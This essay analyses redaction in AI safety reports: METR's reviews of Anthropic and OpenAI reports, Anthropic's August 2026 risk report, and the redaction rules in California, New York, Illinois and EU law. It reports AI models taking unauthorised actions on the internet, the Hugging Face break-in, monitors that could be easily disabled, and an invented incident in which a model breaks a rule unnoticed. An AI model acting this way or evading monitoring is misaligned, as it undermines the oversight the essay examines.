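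The same kind of comparison had mattered in 2025, but this time it counted against Anthropic. METR concluded, partly from private information, that the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be too large for the earlier model's behaviour to offer strong assurance about the later one. A developer therefore can't assume that outside reviewers will always find its secret comparisons reassuring.

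Anthropic could also veto the whole review. But it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use quietly because people would have asked what had happened to the review. METR wants future agreements to give the developer a right to redact but no general veto.

METR (2026) published a review of the report as first received on 11 February and another of a revised version from 3 March, and recommended that readers use the first review. Comparing the reviews shows that two significant and six minor issues disappeared between the versions. Publishing both fixes the problem with the 2025 review, where the earlier criticisms never became public.

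### Missing evidence and removed evidence

METR's next review covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

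METR noted in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The five redacted passages that METR drew on came from its earlier review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report.

The main weakness was in a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent.

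Anthropic could not have solved this by publishing more, because nobody had collected more precise answers. METR recommended surveying more employees and either adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic could fix another problem with the survey by correcting the report's wording, without doing more research. Five employees had at first given answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to make the correction.

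The report also drew on evidence that Anthropic summarised without publishing, including internal research tests and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR saw some of this evidence and found the summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally consistent with what it had seen. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material.

A reviewer who checked only the redactions would have found nothing wrong with this section. A reviewer who can request material beyond the report may find information that the company left out. To notice that evidence was never produced, the reviewer has to ask whether the argument would succeed even if the company published everything it had.

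In its updated review, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it still called that evidence inadequate.

### Redactions in METR's own reports

METR has also published reports of its own with material removed, including its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts in a comment on the forum LessWrong: details and exact wording of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

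Sato's reply addresses the worry that OpenAI influenced METR's conclusions, but it does not settle whether a reader could reach the same conclusions from the public text. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to the checklist had increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. Readers therefore lacked some detail about evidence that METR had found reassuring, even if removing that detail did not change the wording of the conclusions.

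OpenAI kept strong control over later work too. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can check a text for confidential information, but communications staff also protect a company's reputation, so requiring their approval is harder to explain as a way to protect secrets.

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR used nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and had access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR, describes a private report for each company and a public one that summarised the findings across all four.

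Under this arrangement, each company receives a document that can include details about its own systems. The public has only METR's general assurance about what it removed. In a summary across several companies, an editor can also protect a secret by describing a finding without naming the company. Readers then learn that a problem exists but not which developer to question about it.

The heaviest redactions by far came in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier.

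Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing their contents.

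These are material redactions on a much larger scale than those of 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) By his account, METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, so readers have an alarming conclusion without the analysis behind it.

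Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reasons for them were that the information was commercially sensitive and that explaining what was driving the speed-up might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

The second reason is a serious safety argument, because instructions for accelerating AI development could do real harm if it is already moving dangerously fast. But the argument supports removing particular techniques more strongly than it supports removing evidence of how large the speed-up is or how long it might last, unless that evidence would also reveal the techniques. Anthropic described the purpose of the cuts only in general terms, so readers can't tell how much of the removed material was of each kind.

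METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a single reviewer's verdict is less satisfying than it was in 2025. The bird flu board's members disagreed about evidence they had all seen, and another team with METR's access might have interpreted Anthropic's data differently. When evidence is that ambiguous and the company can't publish it, a second independent reviewer would help the public more than a longer description of the redactions.

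Anthropic's right to redact did not prevent the publication of unwelcome conclusions. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 edition and draws on a private version of it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

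## The incident removed whole from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic removed an entire incident from the risk report it published in August 2026, one section of which METR reviewed in November. Anthropic had asked a Claude model with access to its internal records to review a draft of the report. The model judged the incident among the most informative about alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend, and objected to the redaction. Anthropic published the objection but not the incident.

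### Who gets which version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and still applied in August. It contains the four example grounds for redaction (legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy) and the promise to disclose each redaction. Anthropic also aims to keep redactions to a minimum, but the policy has no test that a particular redaction must pass.

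The promise to disclose every redaction was new in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, had the same four grounds for redaction but no such promise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, kept those rules. According to the changelog, Anthropic's previous risk report already met the new standard, so the change formalized an existing practice. The changelog describes the duty a little more loosely than the policy does, as disclosing redactions "at a high level".

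The July version also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full text, from all staff with regular clearance under versions 3.0 and 3.1 to at least 200. The rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and that some information might be "both material to our risk assessment and highly sensitive".

That is an ordinary security precaution, but it weakens one of the policy's checks. Anthropic relies partly on employees to speak up if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them may now be able to compare it with the full text. The two hundred readers still far outnumber METR's small team. These employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, but they would be criticising their own employer's redactions.

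Outside reviewers are supposed to see almost everything. Anthropic can redact their copy only to obey the law or preserve a legal right, not just because a passage is sensitive or might leak. The reviewers may publicly criticise the report and the company's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Since July, Anthropic can also divide a report among several reviewers, provided at least one of them reads each part. This lets a biologist concentrate on the biology, but it may mean that no outsider reads the whole report.

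### When an outside review is automatic

These rules for outside reviewers apply only when there is a review. Anthropic must arrange one when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", so that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions".

| | Covers a highly capable model | Does not cover a highly capable model |
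|---|---|---|
| Significantly redacted | Outside review required | No automatic review |
| Not significantly redacted | No automatic review | No automatic review |

Four parties can judge that a report is significantly redacted: the chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. On a natural reading, the judgement of any one of them is enough.

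The other condition depends on whether Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable, meaning that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. That happens if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI.

Anthropic has made the second route harder to satisfy. Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had seen before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic said that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-reinforcing progress, and that a steady overall pace should not count even if AI was preventing a slowdown.

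This may well be a better definition of the danger. But it also determines when an outsider must check the redactions, and how much readers need that check depends on what is missing from the report.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company's policy therefore did not automatically require a review, however much the company redacted. METR's doubts in November about whether the models were still below the threshold do not change this, because the policy depends on Anthropic's own conclusion.

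The Trust can fill this gap. Version 3.2 of the policy gave it the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of policy updates. The review can cover a whole report or particular sections. It can be public or private, although a private one would leave ordinary readers no better informed.

The Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out. Mowshowitz wrote that if he were the Trust, he would at least request one next time. The Trust is well placed to decide whether to do so, because Anthropic's management has to send it the underlying report and the feedback from staff.

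Anthropic has a reasonable case for not reviewing every report in full. It calls the practice an experiment and points out that no well-established organisations do this work. But checking a single redaction takes much less effort, and the policy lets the Trust ask for a check that small.

### What the August report disclosed

Anthropic published the 186-page report on 14 August. It covers the period up to 15 July. News coverage, such as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), focused on the higher estimate of misalignment risk and an internal model the company did not plan to release.

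The report also described an embarrassing failure. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so no one could review the traffic without going back to the raw transcripts.

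Anthropic then used a model to search the human side of the exchanges for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the transcripts could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

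In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and closed the route the same day.

Anthropic had fixed both problems months before it described them, so the descriptions gave attackers little to use. Describing the missing filters in March would have been dangerous, because anyone who got a job with a suitable contractor might have exploited the gap. Anthropic published the descriptions in August, when the main remaining risk was to its own reputation.

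The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report. The company later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so no check of the report's redactions could have revealed the gap. Anthropic originally rated the risk from its models in February as very low, but now rates it as low.

Anthropic was more guarded about its internal monitoring. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it published how much traffic its automatic monitors cover and said staff review about 50 suspicious cases a week by hand. It also admitted that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When it asked several Claude models to guess the most important weaknesses, none mentioned these.

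This is similar to giving a model a redacted text and asking what is missing. It is less reassuring here, because a model that meant to use a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

### The redacted incident and the model's objection

The report gives no such description of the remaining incident. Before publication, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

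The Next Web reports that the model found the assessment candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. The third criticism was that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version of the incident it had redacted in full, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

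Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. According to The Next Web, it did not express the same regret about the redacted incident.

That answer leaves open the most important question, which is whether Anthropic could have published an abstracted version without doing harm. If Anthropic agrees that it could have, it redacted more than it needed to, despite its aim of minimising redactions. If it thinks even an abstracted version would do harm, it could probably say so in a sentence without revealing anything.

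The redaction also looks material. Anthropic thought its own arguments "likely still support" the old misalignment risk rating of very low. The model wrote that people inside the company had contested the decision to raise it to low, with senior staff on both sides. Mowshowitz, who had only the public version, leaned towards "medium". An incident that is very informative about alignment could have helped readers choose between these ratings, and it might have supported any of them.

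Anthropic might have had several good reasons to redact the incident. The account could reveal a weakness that Anthropic has not fixed, or identify a customer. It could also teach future models how to avoid monitoring, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for withholding details in April. Critics sometimes accept such reasons too. Mowshowitz doubted one of Anthropic's arguments about deliberately sabotaged models, but did not want to explain his doubts in public.

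All of these reasons support removing particular details, though, and the model's objection was about the absence of any account at all.

### How much weight the objection deserves

Mythos 5 had access that outside reviewers rarely get. For its 2025 review, METR had two versions of the report, the company's answers and one employee interview. Mythos 5 could search chat messages, documents and code for facts missing from the draft, so it could check for silent omissions as well as excessive redactions.

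How well it searched is less clear. Twenty-four minutes is a short time to search a whole company's records, even for a fast reader, and Anthropic had recently seen an AI search miss something important. In July it used one to find hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. That search turned up about 141,000 transcripts and three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR. They found a fourth incident in those transcripts.

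The model also had a conflict of interest, which it declared at the start: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." Anthropic had trained it, given it the task and decided what to print. METR would risk its reputation by approving a bad redaction, and it can decline the next job. A model reviewing its own developer's report has neither reason to be careful.

This conflict of interest should lower readers' trust in the model's praise more than in its criticism. A model biased in favour of its developer, or of other Claude models, would have little reason to ask Anthropic to publish more about an incident that might reflect badly on both. Anthropic also had little to gain from inventing an objection to its own redaction. The model's description of the assessment as "largely faithful" is weaker evidence, because a biased reviewer would say the same.

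The model could still be wrong about the abstracted version, because it had information about the contents of the company's records but not about what an attacker or a competitor might add to a vague description. This is the mosaic argument again, and Anthropic's security staff might have had a good answer to the model's claim. The objection is therefore best treated like a complaint from an employee who has read the full text. It gives an independent person a strong reason to examine the redaction, but does not settle whether it was justified.

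### The appendix without a title

The February report also had a large redaction. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists section 7.7 only as "[Appendix redacted]". The other appendices have descriptive titles, such as "Threat model criteria" and "Model weight security".

Anthropic marked this removal before its policy required it to, and the remaining section number shows where the appendix was. But the entry omits the appendix's subject as well as its text. The next appendix begins on the same page, so readers of the public version can't tell how long the original was.

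The February contents page gives readers less information about the appendix than the Air Force's poor first list in *Mead Data*, which at least gave the subject of one withheld memo. Readers also can't tell from the page which of the report's conclusions the appendix supported.

The appendix comes between appendices on the company's protection levels and on preventing the theft of its models. Readers might guess that it also concerns security, though the order of the appendices is weak evidence. Hiding the title protects very little if they are right and misleads them if they are wrong. A title such as "Details of a security measure" would avoid both problems, unless the subject itself is secret.

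Readers of the August report are better off because they know, largely from the model's review, that the missing passage describes an incident and bears on alignment. A reviewer who can describe a redaction's importance may therefore help readers more than a mark that only shows where the redaction is.

### Incidents with outside witnesses

Redacting a whole incident is much harder when someone outside the company knows about it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the three July cases and another involving Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had itself reported the Mythos 5 case on 4 August. During one of the institute's hacking tests, the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

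Anthropic explained the circumstances without giving instructions for repeating them. In the July cases, a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. In the institute's test, the staff deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Both sets of testers intentionally ran the models without their usual hacking safeguards. These facts matter for judging the risk, since bad behavior by a model without its safeguards is weaker evidence about the version customers use.

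The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also had an outside witness. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research investigated separately, so readers had two accounts to compare. However, OpenAI controlled what the investigators could disclose about its systems.

The disclosures also helped people outside OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, the events there led Anthropic to run the search that found its own three incidents. He also used the OpenAI case to criticise Anthropic's definition of misalignment risk, which focuses on intentional harm. He argued that much of the damage at OpenAI was incidental, including damage to the model training process. Readers cannot learn from Anthropic's redacted incident in this way.

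Anthropic accepts this argument in general. The Next Web reports that Anthropic discloses failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. That reason is strongest for the most informative incidents, and according to the model, the redacted incident was one of them.

Members of Congress asked for more detail about the July cases in a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. They asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing firm Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, a question Anthropic had not answered. They also asked whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs, and what had happened to an internal research model involved in one of the incidents. They pointed out that OpenAI had quarantined the model at the centre of its own case and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

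These questions are about who noticed, how long it took and what the company did next, not how the models got into anyone's systems. An editor can usually answer such questions after removing the technical method, although an answer about a monitor that still doesn't work might have to wait until it is fixed.

### What an abstracted account could contain

The following incident is invented, and is not a guess at what Anthropic removed:

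> In spring, a model working inside the company took an action its instructions clearly ruled out. ██████ (two paragraphs on method, public safety). Nobody had asked it to, and it mentioned the rule in its written reasoning. Our monitors did not flag the action, and an employee noticed it nine days later. The model did not reach any system outside the company. We have since changed the monitors. We also repeated the situation 200 times, and the behaviour occurred twice.

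Readers can't repeat the action because they don't know what it was. They can still judge how worrying the incident is, because they are told that the model knew about the rule, the monitors failed, and the repair reduced the problem without ending it. Readers reassured by the report's other descriptions of the company's monitoring would have reason to reconsider.

Some of these sentences might still reveal too much in a real case. If only one team uses models in a particular way, even a vague description could identify that team. The last sentence would encourage an attacker if the remaining weakness were easy to find. An editor could remove either detail and keep the rest, and would need a much stronger reason to remove everything.

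Only someone who has read the redacted incident can say whether Anthropic could write a similar account of it. The Trust could ask an outside reviewer that one question, and the reviewer could publish the answer without describing the incident.

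## What AI laws allow developers to redact

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask a reviewer about the missing incident only because Anthropic's policy gives it that power, and Anthropic can change its policy more easily than it could change a law. Three American states now require AI developers to publish safety documents, and all three limit redaction in almost the same words. The European Union relies on a voluntary code under which developers give the full report to a regulator.

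California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The developer in the invented evaluation used 4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the law would cover it. For this example, we assume it is also a large frontier developer.

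### The documents California makes public

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous levels of capability, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all of this in a system card.

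California's redaction clause covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with these duties. It probably doesn't cover a risk report that a company publishes voluntarily, unless the company also uses the report to comply. System cards are harder to classify, because a card may include a few pages that the law requires among two hundred that it doesn't. The clause does not specify whether its limits apply to the whole card.

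A developer can also bind itself to stricter rules, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for not following its own published framework. If that framework included a promise like Anthropic's to disclose every redaction, breaking the promise could be a violation.

### The permitted grounds

Under AGORA's text, a developer may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. The developer may also redact to comply with federal or state law.

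This list is complete, unlike Anthropic's, which only gives examples. It doesn't include personal privacy or contracts with other companies. To remove personal information for privacy, a developer would need to point to a privacy law that requires it. In the careful version of the invented evaluation, the developer blacked out its supplier's name and gave "contract" as the reason, which would not be enough in California. The developer would have to argue that the name was a trade secret, or write a summary that didn't need the name.

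The word "necessary" sets a strict standard for redaction. If an editor could protect a secret by removing one phrase, it is hard to see how removing the whole page is necessary. But the standard restricts redaction much less for trade secrets. If the protected interest is secrecy itself, any disclosure damages it, so every redaction is necessary. Some American courts used the same circular reasoning about confidential business information.

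The clause does not require developers to weigh the public interest in disclosure. If a redaction is necessary on one of the clause's grounds, the developer can make it, however much readers need the passage.

The developer must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The description only needs as much detail as the concern behind the redaction permits. That limit is sensible, since fully explaining why a passage about a security hole was removed might reveal the hole. But it also lets a developer cite the same concern both to remove a passage and to avoid explaining why.

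California doesn't require developers to mark where they removed text. It is also unclear from the clause whether one general statement can cover many redactions, although the singular "the redaction" suggests that each needs its own explanation.

### Two explanations for one redaction

In the invented evaluation, the filter blocked only 58 per cent of dangerous requests "when testers split a request across several messages". Suppose the developer removes those eight words from its transparency report. SB 53 contains no model explanations, so what counts as sufficient is a matter of interpretation. This one looks insufficient:

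> We made this redaction to protect public safety.

The developer has named a permitted ground, but readers don't learn what kind of information is missing (the natural meaning of "character") or how its release would hurt anyone. The same sentence would fit any public safety redaction in any company's report. American courts rejected agencies' claims about "open and frank discussion" because they were similarly generic.

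The next version should be enough:

> We removed eight words that describe how testers got past our filter. The method needs no technical skill and still works, so a reader could use it against the released model. The filter's success rate against this method remains in the text.

The developer has now described the information, its length and how it could lead to harm. If its security team thought the remark about technical skill was too helpful to attackers, the clause would let the developer leave that remark out.

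California does not require the developer to restore the eight words after it fixes the filter.

The same developer wants to redact its training compute figure. "Compute figure, trade secret" describes the information but barely justifies removing it. A sufficient explanation would also include how a rival could use the number.

### A summary with nothing to redact

The invented developer also has an easier way out. SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, so it might publish only this:

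> We tested whether the model could help with hazardous laboratory work. We conclude that the model adds little to the risk of serious misuse when its filter is in place.

A developer that publishes a summary instead has arguably redacted nothing, so it has no redactions to explain and the five-year rule does not apply. The summary also leaves out that the filter often fails, which readers can learn from the version with eight words redacted, and it has no black bars to show that something is missing.

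Another rule in SB 53 offers some protection by barring developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The summary might break this rule, because it relies on a filter that the developer knows is weak. However, the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the developer could reply that its experts had seen the 58 per cent figure and honestly judged the risk small.

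"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A misleading summary about smaller dangers would not break this rule.

### Reports that only the state reads

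Developers send other documents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must provide a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

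California's AI law exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments, and employees' reports under its whistleblower rules from the state's public records law. The exemption covers each report as a whole, without a harm test or a duty to release the harmless parts.

The legislature's reason was that the reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident. That is plausible for some passages. An incident report written within 15 days could easily describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed, and companies may write more frankly if their reports stay confidential. But the same report must include a date and a short, plain description of what happened. Under the federal segregability rule, officials would have to consider releasing those details even if they withheld the rest.

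Outsiders can expect to learn much less. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other interests. A reader may learn that three models deceived their developers in a year, but not which developers were involved.

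The state can also pass incident reports to federal agencies. California's exemption doesn't bind those agencies. To withhold the reports, they would need an exemption in the federal Freedom of Information Act, perhaps the one for confidential business information.

Many serious events would never be reported to the state, because most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Readers can't tell from the public version of Anthropic's August report whether the missing incident met that definition, and the exemption would apply if they asked California for a matching incident report.

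### New York's lost right of access

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The redaction rule in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) has the same five grounds, duty to explain and five-year retention period as California's.

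The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger because it required a developer to let the state's attorney general read its unredacted safety protocol on request. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* also describes this right of access. The developer had to publish the protocol with "appropriate redactions", in the words of an earlier bill on the New York State Senate's website, and keep the unredacted copy for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years.

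"Appropriate" is vaguer than California's list of grounds for redaction, but the Act before amendment would have let an official compare the redacted and full texts without going to court first. The amended Act gives the public a precise list but drops the official's right to read the full text. This looks like a bad exchange, because the list is most useful to someone who can see what the company removed.

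Some of New York's other changes are stricter than California's rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write rules. Its rules could define an adequate explanation of a redaction. The Act also allows the office to consider further reporting requirements, including making developers send it their frameworks. A rule requiring unredacted frameworks would restore part of what the amendment removed, although a developer might dispute whether the office has the power to make it.

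New York also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests, but the exemption for the assessments refers to reports made under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a copying mistake, since California's exemption cites the correct section. A requester could try to exploit the error, but a court might well follow the evident purpose, because the Act also calls for a way to submit the assessments confidentially.

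### The Illinois auditor

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 and was the first state law to require annual independent audits. California's bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly.

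From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor each year to check that it complies with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The redaction clause, which copies California's, is in the same section of the law. A thorough auditor should therefore check whether each redaction was necessary and whether the company explained it.

The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act". None of the three states' redaction clauses gives anyone else a similar right.

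To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Similar rules worked for residents who wanted to look up one chemical plant, but an auditor comparing two versions of a long system card needs notes and, without them, may check only a few passages.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and explain what kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a copy with "appropriate redactions" and a high-level summary of the findings.

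So the developer can also redact the audit report on its redactions. It seems to be limited to the same grounds as before, because it publishes the audit report to comply with the same section. On that reading, it could not remove a finding for being unfavourable, a rule Dario Amodei also proposed for outside evaluators. But if the auditor writes that the developer had no good reason to hide its filter's failure rate, the developer might say that this sentence reveals a security weakness, and it decides first whether to publish the sentence.

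METR's agreements with Anthropic allowed METR to tell the public whether important material was missing from its reviews. Illinois's audit provisions don't give the auditor that right, and they let the developer impose confidentiality requirements. A developer could still choose to let the auditor make such a statement under their contract.

State officials get little more access than the public. The developer must send a redacted copy of the audit report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and give them access to the report on request, again "with redactions". Elsewhere, the Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests. The drafters apparently expected officials to hold one sometimes, but the audit provisions don't specify how officials would get it.

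*Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The state laws compare as follows:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Framework, transparency report and audit report |
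| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Same | Same |
| Reason required | Character and justification, as far as the concern permits | Same | Same |
| Outside reader with a right to the full text | None in the redaction clause | None in the redaction clause; the June 2025 version gave access to the attorney general | Annual auditor |
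| How long the developer keeps the full text | Five years | Five years | Five years; for the audit report, while it deploys the model plus five years |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million, according to Carahsoft |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

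### The full report in Europe

American developers write their safety documents for the public and keep the parts they redact. Under the EU's code, a developer writes the full report for a regulator, and the public may get a shorter version.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can also use the code to assess whether companies that rely on it are complying with the Act.

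A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has to give the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" before it places a model on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the report describes how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, the code's term for the largest dangers. The published version can be a summary with sensitive material removed.

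If the hypothetical developer signed the code, the AI Office could read about the split requests and judge whether the filter was good enough to support the conclusion. A California official could read only the public text, unless the state started legal proceedings or an employee came forward.

The European public may be worse off than the official, though. As in California, a summary can leave out a bad result without showing where it was. Readers would need the AI Office to confirm that the summary was fair, as the European Medicines Agency does when it compares each drug company's redactions with the full report. But BCLP describes only a duty to submit the model report, so the AI Office has less leverage than the medicines agency, whose approval drug companies need.

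A member of the public could ask the Commission for the full report under the EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, and the company could object on commercial grounds. The Commission would also need to consider the AI Act's own confidentiality rule. PTC lost its case over its clinical report, which suggests that a company should identify particular confidential passages instead of claiming that the whole document is confidential, but that case was about medicines, not AI.

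### Who decides what is necessary

The obvious objection to the American clause is that the company decides whether its own redaction is necessary. It knows what the passage contains and benefits if a damaging result stays hidden. A federal agency also makes the first decision about what to redact from its records, but a requester can sue. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and New York's Act explicitly gives private citizens no right to sue.

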